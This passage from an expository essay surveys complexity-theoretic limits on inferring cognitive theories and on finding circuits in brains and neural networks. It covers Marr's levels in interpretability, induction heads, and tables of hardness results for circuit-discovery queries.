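The analysis uses "tractable" to mean polynomial-time, although van Rooij, a co-author, had earlier recommended the fixed-parameter definition for theories of the mind. The choice has limited practical effect, because the fixed-parameter definition would count even an unusable method as tractable. Checking a description is fast, so trying every description of up to K symbols is fixed-parameter tractable with K as the parameter. But an alphabet of 30 characters gives about 6 × 10¹⁴ strings of ten characters, and a journal article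 has tens of thousands of characters.

The words "for some languages" matter more, as the menu example shows. That problem is easy under the stated definition of consistency, because Conjectura can set the threshold so low that every option passes, and the theory then allows every choice and fits any data. Rich and colleagues report that their results hold under other definitions of consistency, but the example still shows that difficulty depends on which explanations are allowed. A blog commentary, Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025), takes the theorems to mean that the inference problems that define cognitive science are intractable, which is a stronger claim than that the problem is hard for some languages.

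In an imaginary dialogue by Rich and colleagues, a character called Conjectura objects that real researchers have already narrowed the options to a favourite type of cognitive architecture. The reply is that the problem stays intractable even for systems with few internal states and simple rules, and that Conjectura surely thinks human cognition is more complex than that.

This reply is insufficient because hardness for a simple class of explanations doesn't automatically carry over to a richer one. Allowing more complex explanations enlarges the search, but it also adds more possible solutions. Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant gave a well-known example in 1988. Suppose we want a logical formula that separates some positive examples from some negative ones. If the formula must consist of three lists of conditions joined by "or", finding one that fits is NP-hard. If it may come from a certain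 broader class, which can express all of those formulas and more, finding one takes only polynomial time. Showing that a given research framework is in Conjectura's position therefore requires its own proof.

Other objections in the dialogue are weaker. Conjectura says that real data are noisy and incomplete, and the reply is that such data can hardly make the truth easier to find. Conjectura then says that explanations are only approximate and need not fit all the data, but the problem remains intractable even if they have to fit only half.

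### What Conjectura should do

The practical advice is not to turn theorising into a fixed procedure. A scientist who follows one may believe that it covers all the possible explanations when it explores only a small fraction of them. The scientist may also be tempted to assume that the mind is simpler than it is, because otherwise the procedure would never finish. Rich and colleagues compare their theorems with the "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning, which says roughly that no single algorithm is best for every learning problem, so people who know the theorem don't look for one.

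They also recommend pluralism, meaning that the research community should tolerate an unlimited variety of approaches, because a fixed number of procedures running in parallel cannot solve an intractable problem. This is true, but it supports the advice only weakly. Even a large and varied community is finite, so it gains as little against exponential growth as extra processors do. Variety is easier to defend on the more modest ground that researchers with different assumptions are less likely to get stuck in the same place.

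### Counting experiments on a brain

Conjectura sees only behaviour. A neuroscientist can also look inside the system and interfere with it, which might make the inference much easier. Venkatakrishnan Ramaswamy, at the National Centre for Biological Sciences in Bangalore, had already studied this case in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (2019), asking how many experiments it would take to find out how an animal's neurons produce one particular behaviour.

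Ramaswamy imagines an animal trained on a task such as recognising an odour. An experimenter can stimulate or silence any set of its neurons, record the activity of all of them, and see whether the animal still behaves correctly. The experimenter also has the connectome, a complete map of the connections between neurons. Ramaswamy calls a set of neurons a degenerate circuit if the animal still behaves correctly when every neuron outside the set is silenced. The whole brain is always a degenerate circuit, so the interesting task is to find small ones. He calls a set vital if it shares at least one neuron with every degenerate circuit. Silencing a vital set therefore always stops the animal from behaving correctly.

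He poses six problems about such sets, including finding the smallest degenerate circuit, finding the neurons that are vital on their own, and counting the minimal vital sets of a given size. For each, he gives a reduction from a known NP-complete problem. He concludes that, unless P = NP, every method sometimes needs exponentially many experiments. Strictly, P ≠ NP rules out only a polynomial number, and excluding everything below exponential growth requires a stronger conjecture. The argument also assumes that the experimenter can quickly work out which experiment to do next.

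If the number of experiments grows exponentially with the number of neurons, there are too many to run even for a roundworm. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which form about 8 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Ramaswamy points out that even a *linear* number of experiments is too many for most animals of interest, because they have more neurons than there are seconds in their lives. One experiment every second for an 80-year human life, about 2.5 billion seconds, would allow one experiment for every 34 neurons in the human brain.

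Some questions remain tractable, such as how to find what Ramaswamy calls a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it, though others may be superfluous. Experimenters can find one by binary search. The behaviour appears when all the neurons are active and disappears when none are, so in any ordering of the neurons there is one whose addition to those before it restores the behaviour. Experimenters can locate that neuron by activating the neurons up to the midpoint of the remaining range and checking for the behaviour, which halves the range each time. For a hundred billion neurons this takes about 40 experiments.

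Ramaswamy acknowledges that his hardness results concern the worst case, so the circuits in real brains may be easier to analyze. But he is worried because the hard circuits he constructs look rather simple. They only map a stimulus to a response, and he expects circuits that do more complicated things to be at least as hard. His expectation is plausible but unproved, because evolved brains may have regularities that his circuits lack.

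### Starting from the hardware or from the function

Neuroscientists also disagree about where to begin. In *The Brain from Inside Out* (2019), György Buzsáki argued that they should start with brain mechanisms and ask what behaviour these produce. He thought too many of his colleagues take a word such as "imagination" from psychology or philosophy and then look for it in the brain, with little guarantee that any distinct mechanism corresponds to it. His approach is implementation-first, because it starts from the lowest of Marr's levels. Function-first researchers ask what problem the brain solves and then look for the mechanism that solves it.

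Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, defended the second approach, mainly with examples. Fibres of systematically different lengths carry signals to certain neurons in a barn owl, delaying the signals by different amounts. The delays make sense once we know that the owl locates sounds in the dark, and it is hard to imagine anyone measuring them so carefully without some such capacity in mind. The worm's wiring diagram is complete, yet the neuroscientist Tony Movshon said in 2012 that the diagram alone had explained nothing. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that ran old video games. The chip's design is fully known, but the methods did not reveal how it worked. Buzsáki had cited the discovery of DNA as a success for working from the inside out. Poeppel and Adolfi replied that biologists had inferred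 the main principles of genetics from outward evidence long before anyone knew what a gene was made of.

Poeppel and Adolfi claim only that working from the inside out always relies on some prior idea of what the mechanism is for, not that it fails. A defender of Buzsáki could say that the disappointing cases show only that our tools are still limited. A wiring diagram, for instance, doesn't show how strongly each neuron drives the next or what the neurons are doing at a given moment.

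In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) consider a researcher who has access to a neural network, a stimulus, a behaviour of interest and a systematic way of experimenting. The researcher must find a circuit that is sufficient to produce the behaviour in response to the stimulus. They prove that this task is computationally hard and inapproximable. People often assume that the main obstacles are incomplete maps and limited powers to observe neurons and interfere with them, but the task remains hard when these and many other obstacles are removed.

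This undermines the idea that better instruments alone will let neuroscientists work out function from hardware. It gives less support to starting with the function, because the behaviour is part of the input to the problem, and a researcher who began with the function faces the same search when looking for its circuit. Rich and colleagues had shown that inferring functions from behaviour can be intractable too. Starting with the function does have one advantage, since a theory of what the mind computes can be worth having before anyone has found the circuit.

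Adolfi's doctoral dissertation at the University of Bristol, *Computational Meta-Theory in Cognitive Science* (2023), develops a general framework for this kind of analysis. "Meta-theory" here means the study of how scientists arrive at theories. Adolfi says he aims to characterise the scope and limits of the procedures scientists use to discover explanations of natural and artificial cognition, including what those procedures can formally guarantee.

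### From graphs to artificial networks

Ramaswamy remarks that his results would hold even for an exact simulation of a neural circuit that the experimenter could manipulate at will. An artificial network is much like such a simulation. But in their 2025 paper on circuit discovery, Adolfi and colleagues held that the earlier work could not inform the search for circuits in artificial networks, because it covered only a few queries about abstract graphs representing biological networks.

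A graph consists only of points and links, whereas an artificial network also has weights, biases and a fixed rule for each unit. A problem that is hard for a broad class of systems can be easy for a narrower one, as with the travelling salesman problem. Proving that circuits are hard to find in artificial networks therefore requires hard cases built from such networks.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) applied this analysis to the reverse-engineering of multi-layer perceptrons in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*. The paper, which they presented to the Cognitive Science Society, addresses a set of hopes about artificial networks that they call the folklore of the field. Many neuroscientists expect such networks to be easier to understand than brains because researchers can read every weight and switch off any unit. Some linguists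 and psychologists think a network trained on enough text must contain a theory of language that we only have to extract. Engineers hope methods tested on small networks will scale to models with billions of parameters.

The paper tests these hopes on two circuit queries, both of which are NP-hard. The local query is whether a perceptron has a circuit of at most u units that reproduces the whole network's output on one given input. The global query is whether it has such a circuit that works on every input.

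One of the proofs uses the clique problem, the doorman's search for a group of guests who are all friends. To look for a group of four, the proof builds a network with an input unit, a layer with one unit per guest, a layer with one unit per friendship, and an output unit. A friendship unit switches on only if both of its guests' units are on, and the output switches on only if at least six friendship units are on, because four people form six pairs. The smallest circuit that could keep the output on has 12 units: six friendship units, four guest units, the input and the output. It exists only if the six friendships all lie among the same four people, since six friendships spread over five people would need 13 units. A fast way to tell whether a 12-unit circuit exists would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether four guests are all friends. The same construction works for groups of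 any size.

A small clique corresponds to a small circuit, so the construction also carries over the W[1]-hardness of clique. With circuit size as the parameter, neither query is fixed-parameter tractable unless FPT = W[1], even when the network also has few inputs and outputs and only small weights and biases. Looking only for small circuits therefore does not make the search tractable in the worst case.

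Approximation helps only to a limited extent. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest. To show this, they join several copies of a hard network into a larger one. If a method is never more than, say, five units over the minimum and the network contains six copies, the method must get at least one copy exactly right, which would solve the original problem. They also rule out methods that come as close as one likes in percentage terms, within ten per cent, one per cent and so on, each in polynomial time. But this second result leaves open a cruder guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the minimum size. They derive the result from vertex cover, a problem that has such a guarantee.

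A further theorem, which depends on additional conjectures, rules out efficient methods that are wrong in only a small number of cases. This does not cover a method that fails on one network in a thousand, because it would fail on exponentially many networks, which is too many to count as a small number.

Adolfi and colleagues conclude that full access to a network does not translate directly into efficient answers about it, which follows from their proofs. They also say that, if their results hold more generally, theoretical insights inside trained networks could be just as hard to discover as those outside. This second claim goes further than the proofs support, because two NP-hard problems can differ greatly in practical difficulty, and access does remove one of the obstacles that Ramaswamy identified. An animal dies before anyone can silence each of its neurons in turn, but an engineer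 can copy a network, run the copies in parallel and ablate every unit. Methods that need a linear or even quadratic number of experiments are therefore infeasible for a human brain but may be practical for an artificial network. However, no such method can answer the two queries correctly in every case unless P = NP.

The paper's main recommendation is to look for tractable methods by adding information or restrictions. Researchers could find out which constraints on the architecture, weights or range of inputs make a query easier, then design algorithms that exploit them. Van Rooij recommends the same strategy for intractable theories of the mind. Adolfi and colleagues also urge interpretability researchers to draw on older fields that have faced similar problems, and warn that whole research programmes can otherwise follow untested intuitions.

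They accept that reverse-engineering a trained network could be useful for safety but caution against relying on it as a shortcut. They doubt that postponing a safety problem until after training, in the hope that interpretability will solve it, makes the problem more tractable. They suggest dealing directly with the choice of training data and, where the concern is environmental, the energy that training consumes.

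## How have Marr's levels been used to interpret neural networks?

Besides complexity theory, cognitive scientists have brought to interpretability Marr's distinction between the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) turned this distinction into a method for explaining neural networks. Two of the paper's four authors, Adolfi and David Poeppel, had written the earlier defence of function-first neuroscience.

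Critics say that interpretability researchers have no shared idea of what it means to understand a network, and that their methods can create a false sense of understanding. Vilas and colleagues reply that neuroscientists have faced the same problems for longer and have found ways to deal with them.

### Lessons from neuroscience

Vilas and colleagues argue that explaining a network's behaviour requires describing what each part involved does and how the parts work together. Researchers often treat a behaviour as explained once they have found the parts that cause it. For example, researchers traced a GPT model's factual knowledge to its middle layers, but Hase and colleagues found that intervening in the layers that carry a fact does not reliably change the fact. Similarly, neuroscientists knew for a long time which brain circuits were involved in speech, but they understood what each one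 did only after someone proposed the steps by which a listener gets from sound to meaning.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a part. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) lists single units, circuits, learned features and the activity of whole populations of units as candidates. Vilas and colleagues complain that researchers often choose among these out of habit, and suggest choosing the parts that best match the steps of a plausible procedure. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* questions whether small parts are the right place to look, since meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracing molecules. This is a good objection to studying a network only neuron by neuron, but a weaker one against Vilas and colleagues, who allow explanations that ignore neurons altogether.

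Their last lesson concerns researchers who want to study networks from the smallest parts up, without any prior theory. These researchers still have to choose which parts to record, what to disturb and which behaviours to watch, and those choices rest on untested assumptions. Wiring diagrams disappointed neuroscientists partly because a circuit rarely corresponds to just one function. But Vilas and colleagues think that advocates of starting from the function have overpromised too, and they recommend combining the two approaches.

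### What a full explanation contains

Vilas and colleagues use four levels instead of the usual three. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed four in 1976, but later writers dropped one. Vilas and colleagues' running example is factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

At the computational level, the researcher defines the task. The input is a subject and a relation, here "France" and "capital", and the output is the attribute that completes a true fact from a fixed domain such as political geography. The researcher should also say why the model does this, for instance because its users expect true answers. This definition describes a capacity, which differs from the behaviour that suggested it. For example, a model that sorts photographs of animals from photographs of objects may have learned what animals look like, or only that they tend to appear on grass.

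The definition must also describe something the network could feasibly compute. Vilas and colleagues point out that a researcher can easily write down a capacity that is uncomputable, intractable or beyond what the network's architecture can do. Suppose someone claimed that a language model recognizes analogies by finding the best mapping in Gentner's sense. The work a transformer does for each new token, a word or piece of a word, grows only polynomially with the length of the text. Structure mapping is NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, no transformer can find the best mapping for every pair of descriptions unless it first writes out an impractically long chain of reasoning. A researcher could therefore reject the claim, as stated, without examining the network's internals.

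At the algorithmic level, the researcher proposes a procedure. Vilas and colleagues adapt one in which the subject and the relation each raise the scores of associated words, and the model outputs the word with the highest total. "France" might raise "Paris" and "wine", and "capital" might raise "Paris" and "Rome", so "Paris" gets the highest total. A model that works this way might wrongly name Sydney as the capital of Australia, because Sydney is so strongly associated with Australia. We wouldn't expect that mistake from a model that looked facts up in a table, so a pattern of errors can help distinguish the two procedures.

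The restored level contains primitives, the basic operations from which the network builds its procedures. One candidate is a key-value memory, in which one set of weights detects a pattern such as "France" and a paired set adds the associated information. At the implementational level, researchers then identify the layers that contain these memories. Findings at each level limit what is plausible at the others, and a change at one means revising the rest.

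To test such an explanation, Vilas and colleagues recommend making predictions about every component and comparing them with those of rival mechanisms and with an untrained network. The tests should be severe, meaning that a wrong explanation would probably fail them. Researchers can check a method's severity by trying it on a system whose design is already known. A good explanation should also account for the model's failures, cover the varied prompts that real users write, and hold for other subjects and other models. Checking whether it holds for other models can take a lot of work. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), comparing interpretations of two models ordinarily requires fully interpreting each one first.

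### A repeated sequence at three levels

Language models are good at continuing a sequence that has already appeared in their input. For example, a model should predict "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" (Davies and Khakzar, 2024, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*). This behaviour is simple enough to show what an account at each of Marr's three levels includes and how it could fail.

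At the **computational** level, the model takes a sequence of tokens and outputs the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the last token in the sequence. Models do this because text repeats itself. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that 31.7 per cent of the tokens in their training text completed a pair that had already appeared in the same stretch of text.

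Random tokens can test whether a model copies, because a model that has only memorised common phrases will fail on them. Şahin and colleagues showed models 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again. A quarter of the way through training, an ordinary model supplied the missing token 93.7 per cent of the time. To test whether models learn to copy because training rewards it, they trained a second model on the same text but ignored its predictions wherever copying would have given the right answer. This model scored 13.3 per cent. A control model for which they ignored the same number of randomly chosen predictions scored 93.5 per cent.

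The definition above is still ambiguous. In the sequence A B C D B E A B, the last token has appeared twice before, followed once by C and once by E. A model that matches only the last token and uses the most recent match will predict E, but one that matches the last two tokens will predict C. These are different functions, and a few such inputs can show that at least one of them is wrong.

At the algorithmic level, the usual account has three steps. Each position records which token came before it. The model then searches for a position whose record matches the current token, and raises the probability of the token it finds there. In the example, "ley" carries a record of "Durs", which the second "Durs" matches. A rival procedure would measure the distance between repetitions and copy the token at that distance. Both procedures work on a sequence that simply repeats, but only matching still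 works if we present the same pairs in a new order. We could also overwrite the record at "ley". A model that relies on matching should then no longer predict "ley".

At the **implementational level**, attention heads in a transformer bring information from earlier positions to later ones. On this account, "previous-token heads" make the records, and "induction heads" in later layers find the match and copy the token. If so, ablating these heads should destroy the behaviour, and ablating other heads should affect it much less.

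The evidence for this is good but incomplete. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that models got much worse at learning from examples in the prompt when the experimenters ablated just 1 per cent of the induction heads. Blocking only the matching pattern in some of these heads did about as much damage as removing them entirely, which suggests that they mainly contribute matching. But *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which copying declined almost steadily as they removed heads, starting with those that copied least. A few heads may therefore do the matching, while nearly all of them contribute to copying. That would undermine the implementational account but not the algorithmic one.

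The example also shows what can go wrong when researchers don't define the task. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, that is, in a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. Şahin and colleagues distinguish tasks whose answer can be copied from the prompt from those that require a new answer, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" (answer "Cairo"). On 34 tasks of the second kind, the model with little incentive to copy averaged 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model. When the examples never contained the right answer, that model averaged 22.1 per cent, against 15.1 for the ordinary one. The main results come from one training run for each model, and copying was reduced but not eliminated. Still, the results suggest that "in-context learning" covers at least two capacities,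 and that an explanation of one may not explain the other.

### Where the frameworks disagree

Davies and Khakzar compare the turn to mechanisms in AI with psychology's move in the 1960s from studying stimulus and response to studying mental processes. They divide interpretability into semantic interpretation, which identifies what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which identifies what it does with those representations. Both belong to Marr's middle level. In the repeated sequence, semantic interpretation covers the record stored at "ley", and algorithmic interpretation covers the matching procedure.

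Semantic and algorithmic work have different weaknesses. A common semantic method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from a network's activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network might never use it. Davies and Khakzar identify another problem with algorithmic work. As of 2024, they knew of no circuit in a realistic language model that researchers had found without first specifying the algorithm to look for. Such searches can confirm a hypothesis but are unlikely to turn up an algorithm that nobody has thought of.

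Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, identify the computational level with the training objective. Engineers wrote this objective, so it is more definite than the capacities that Vilas and colleagues ask researchers to define. For most language models, the objective is to predict the next token. McCoy and colleagues had inferred from this that a model should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where frequency is irrelevant. When they asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to count letters, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

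The frameworks also differ over which of Marr's levels a circuit belongs to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say we already know essentially everything about a network's implementation, because it consists of matrix multiplications that anyone with the weights can inspect. Anything left to discover is therefore at the higher levels.

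| Framework | What the implementational level covers | Where induction heads or circuits belong |
|---|---|---|
| Vilas and colleagues | Parts of the network that carry out primitives | Primitives |
| Ku and colleagues | Artificial neurons, circuits and patterns of activity | Implementational |
| Davies and Khakzar | The physical or software medium | Algorithmic |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs them | Algorithmic, by implication |

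Some of this disagreement is only about words, but it affects what people think they have achieved. Ku and colleagues treat finding the induction heads as answering an implementational question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it helps only if it reveals the steps of the network's computation, because they require an explanation to match the network's intermediate states as well as its outputs.

A deeper difference concerns approximation. Ku and colleagues recommend comparing language models with ideal Bayesian reasoners, and say this is useful even if the models only roughly approximate the ideal. Van Rooij objects to pairing an intractable function with a fast heuristic. The two positions conflict if the ideal is meant to describe what the model computes, but not if it is only a benchmark for finding interesting errors.

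Vilas and colleagues say much about how to build an explanation but less about how to choose between two finished ones. Researchers have faced this problem, as two teams gave inconsistent explanations of how the same model performs a mathematical task. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose comparing explanations by qualities that philosophers of science associate with truth, such as simplicity, accuracy, success on new data and being hard to vary. They score an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, minus its complexity, and call it hard to vary if no small change would improve the score. For example, adding an exception that takes 20 bits to write down and makes the data 32 times more probable would raise the log probability by five bits but the complexity by 20, so the score would fall. The score depends on how complexity is measured,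 however, and one of the measures they suggest, the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation, is uncomputable. In practice, researchers would need a cruder substitute.

### Do the levels fit a trained network?

It is less clear what the computational level of a language model should be than that of Marr's cash register, because someone designed the register to add but nobody designed the model to repeat sequences. The training objective is one answer, but it is the same for every behaviour of the model, so it doesn't determine whether the model matches one token or two. It also doesn't determine which general description to use. The LessWrong forum post *three levels for large language model cognition* lists several goals that people commonly attribute to language models.

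I think the better answer combines the two views, and Şahin and colleagues' experiment shows how.

A researcher defines the capacity and then uses the training objective to explain why the network has it. The researcher can test this explanation by changing the objective and retraining the network, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution without a particular selection pressure to see whether an ability disappears.

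It is less clear whether the levels can be studied separately. A conventional program can run on different hardware, but a neural network's weights serve as both program and machinery. Ku and colleagues concede that networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementational levels. Vilas and colleagues think the implementational level is easy to recognise because it is described in architectural terms, such as layers and attention heads. But "induction head" names a component by what it does, so the term belongs to both the algorithmic and implementational vocabularies. The philosophers Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) treat the levels as distinct contributions to one explanation, which requires only that each level explains something the others don't.

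A more serious problem is that knowing two of the levels may not be enough to determine the third. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Although they knew the function and every weight, they found 85 different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. They then tested two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, and the other checks for "A but not B" or "B but not A". For both algorithms, changing an intermediate value always had the same effect as the corresponding change in the network.

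Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has a single ideal explanation. These results show that a standard test may fail to identify that explanation, though they do not disprove the claim. Méloux and colleagues mention Vilas and colleagues' framework as a possible remedy because it requires several kinds of evidence. The framework might help if only one of the algorithms also predicted the network's errors or appeared in other networks. Nobody has shown that such requirements would usually leave just one candidate.

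Interpretability results also seem to have depended little on the levels. Vilas and colleagues illustrate their framework with an existing account of factual recall rather than a new discovery, and they cite the 2022 work on induction heads as an example of the bottom-up approach they criticise. However, that work supports part of their case. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defined the heads by what they do on repeated random tokens, because analysing the weights directly is much more complicated in large models. This definition made it possible to look for the heads in larger models. McCoy and colleagues' prediction about common answers also came from a computational-level analysis, but it concerned behaviour, not internal mechanisms. Defining the function has therefore been useful, but the benefit of the full framework has not yet been shown.

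### From a question to a query

Complexity analysis needs only the computational level, and it applies that level to the researcher's task instead of the network's. "Which part of the model is responsible for repetition?" is not yet a computational problem, so its complexity can't be studied. A precise version might be "Given a transformer, one repeated sequence and a number k, is there a set of at most k attention heads that produces the same next token when all other heads output zero?"

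The researcher could ask about every repeated sequence instead of one, require the same probabilities instead of the same top choice, or replace the missing heads' outputs with their averages. Each change produces a different problem, which may be easier or harder. The number of sets to search also depends on which parts of the model the researcher chooses. A model with 144 attention heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads, which is too many to try but far fewer than the possible sets of its neurons. Davies and Khakzar note that researchers often work with heads for this reason and therefore miss any circuits inside the multi-layer perceptrons.

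Once researchers have fixed these details, they can prove how hard the query is for any method, whether or not the network divides neatly into Marr's levels. When presenting their 2025 paper, Adolfi and colleagues said that there had been too little theoretical work on which queries are viable, and that the queries' intrinsic complexity was unknown.

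## What has been proved about finding circuits in a neural network?

In their 2025 paper, Adolfi and colleagues analysed this complexity for the two queries they had studied in 2024 and for others that correspond to methods interpretability researchers use, such as ablation. Most of the queries are intractable in the worst case, but a few less demanding ones have fast algorithms.

### Building a query

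The queries follow a template in which each one starts from a multi-layer perceptron and requires a circuit with a certain property, such as reproducing the network's output on its own. The researcher chooses the coverage, meaning whether the circuit must have the property locally, on given inputs, or globally, on every possible input. The researcher also decides whether to accept a circuit of any size, set a maximum size, or require the smallest one in the network. The circuit may also have to be minimal, meaning that no smaller circuit inside it has the same property.

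A minimal circuit is not always the smallest one. Suppose the only feuds on the doorman's guest list are between one person and ten others. Turning away all ten is a minimal solution, because letting any of them in would start a fight. But turning away only the person they all feud with is a smaller solution.

These choices give ten queries for each property, since the smallest circuit is always minimal. Some of these queries are trivial. For example, if the circuit can be any size and need not be minimal, the whole network is a correct answer.

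Adolfi and colleagues also match each kind of circuit with what a researcher could use it to describe, explain, predict or control. The table below illustrates this with the toy network from the first section. Units 1 and 2 each compute A + B − 1, unit 3 computes A − B, and the output is 1 if the three results add up to at least 1. Both inputs are 1 unless the table gives other values, and only the three middle units are candidates.

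| Query | What the researcher looks for | Toy example | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Units that reproduce the output on their own | Unit 1 | A short description of the behaviour; if the circuit is minimal, ablating any unit breaks it |
| Ablation | Units whose removal changes the whole network's output | Units 1 and 2 together | Explaining what the network needs as it stands; breaking the behaviour |
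| Clamping | Units that change the output when held at a fixed value | Unit 3 held at 1, with both inputs 0 | As for ablation |
| Patching | Units that give the output for another input when they take their values from it | Unit 1, with its value copied from inputs 1, 1 to inputs 0, 0 | Finding what drives a behaviour; steering or editing the network |
| Necessary circuit | Units that include at least one member of every sufficient circuit | Units 1 and 2 | Finding key steps; breaking every circuit for the behaviour |
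| Robustness | Whether the output survives the removal of any k units from a given set | Yes for k = 1, no for k = 2 | Measuring redundancy; predicting which damage is harmless |
| Gnostic neurons | Units that respond to every example of a concept and to no counterexample | Units 1 and 2, for "both inputs are 1" | Editing a concept |

Ablation and necessary circuits give the same answer here, but they can differ. For example, a network might have a driver unit that turns the output on, a brake unit that turns it off, and a release unit that disables the brake. Removing the release unit changes the output because the brake then takes effect. But the release unit is not necessary, since the driver alone can turn the output on.

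Under the published definition of a necessary circuit, the output unit alone is always a correct answer, because every circuit contains it. The hardness proof and the results below use a version of the definition restricted to the units between input and output.

### Why small circuits are hard to find

The basic query is the bounded local sufficient circuit:

- **Given:** a multi-layer perceptron M, an input x, and a whole number u no greater than the number of units in M.
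- **Find:** a circuit C in M with at most u units such that C(x) = M(x). If there is none, answer "none".

Here C(x) is the output when only the units in C and the connections among them remain. The input and output units always stay.

This problem is NP-hard because we can translate the clique problem into it, as in the earlier example with four friends and 12 units. For a group of any size k, the network has four layers:

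1. One input unit, which receives a 1.
2. One unit per guest. It has bias 0 and receives the input with weight 1, so it outputs 1.
3. One unit per friendship. It has bias −1 and receives the units of the two friends with weight 1. It therefore outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise.
4. One output unit, which adds up the friendship units and has bias −(k(k − 1)/2 − 1). It gives 1 if at least k(k − 1)/2 friendship units are on.

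All other weights are 0. We can assume the guest list contains at least k(k − 1)/2 friendships, because otherwise no group of k mutual friends exists. The full network then outputs 1. We set the size limit u to k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2, which is 57 for a group of ten.

If the group exists, its guest and friendship units, together with the input and the output, form a circuit of exactly the permitted size that outputs 1. Conversely, any circuit that outputs 1 needs at least k(k − 1)/2 friendship units and the guest units they depend on. Fewer than k people can't have that many friendships among themselves, so a circuit within the size limit must contain exactly k guests who are all friends with each other.

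The proof that the global query is NP-hard uses the same network. The network's single input is either 0 or 1, and when it is 0, the full network and any circuit in it both output 0. A circuit that works when the input is 1 therefore works on every input.

The query remains hard even for shallow networks. This network has only four layers however long the guest list is, so the W[1]-hardness described earlier still holds when depth is also a parameter. Only the network's width grows with the guest list. If depth and width are both parameters, the query is fixed-parameter tractable, but only because together they limit the size of the whole network, so we can try every subset of its units.

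### One input or all inputs

To check a proposed circuit on one input, we run it and compare its output with the network's. The local query is therefore in NP, and because it is also NP-hard, it is NP-complete. This means a researcher can translate the query into a satisfiability problem and give it to an existing program that often solves such problems quickly.

The global query has no comparable check. A network with 100 binary inputs has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible inputs, and a circuit might fail on just one of them. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this query is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP. An NP problem is to decide whether some solution passes a quick test, while in a Σ₂ᵖ problem the solution must pass every one of a possibly exponential number of quick tests. Here the solution is a circuit, and each input is a test. If Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP, as most specialists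 believe, the global query can't be efficiently translated into satisfiability.

The proof starts from formulas that are always true, such as "it is raining, or it is not raining, or it is Tuesday", which remains always true without its last part. Deciding whether some k parts of such a formula are enough to keep it always true is Σ₂ᵖ-hard when each part may combine three statements or their negations. The reduction builds a network with one input per statement and two units per part of the formula. Another unit blocks the output unless the circuit keeps every unit that represents a statement or its negation. A circuit that works on all inputs can therefore omit only units for unnecessary parts of the formula.

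Adolfi and colleagues think the gap between local and global queries partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a simplified account of a network matches it on test data but fails elsewhere. Unit 1 alone does this in the toy network. The theorem helps explain why researchers rarely obtain circuits with a global guarantee. It doesn't show that a circuit found on one set of inputs will usually fail on others, because that depends on the network.

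### Results for the other queries

The other proofs use two more hard problems. In the dominating set problem, we choose k guests so that every other guest is friends with at least one of them. In the hitting set problem, we choose k people so that every committee on a given list includes at least one of them.

The classes coNP and Π₂ᵖ in the table are NP and Σ₂ᵖ with "yes" and "no" exchanged. Robustness belongs with them because one set of units that breaks the behaviour proves the answer is no, but no short proof of a yes is known.

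| Query | Local | Global | Source of hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit, bounded size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Clique; always-true formulas (global) |
| Sufficient circuit, minimal, any size | Open | Open | |
| Sufficient circuit, quasi-minimal | Polynomial time | Open | |
| Ablation | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Clique |
| Clamping | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Clique |
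| Patching | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Dominating set |
| Patching, quasi-minimal | Polynomial time | Open | |
| Necessary circuit | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Hitting set |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ | Ablation, with the answers reversed |
| Robustness, few units tested | FPT | FPT if there are also few inputs; otherwise open | |
| Gnostic neurons | Polynomial time | Open | |

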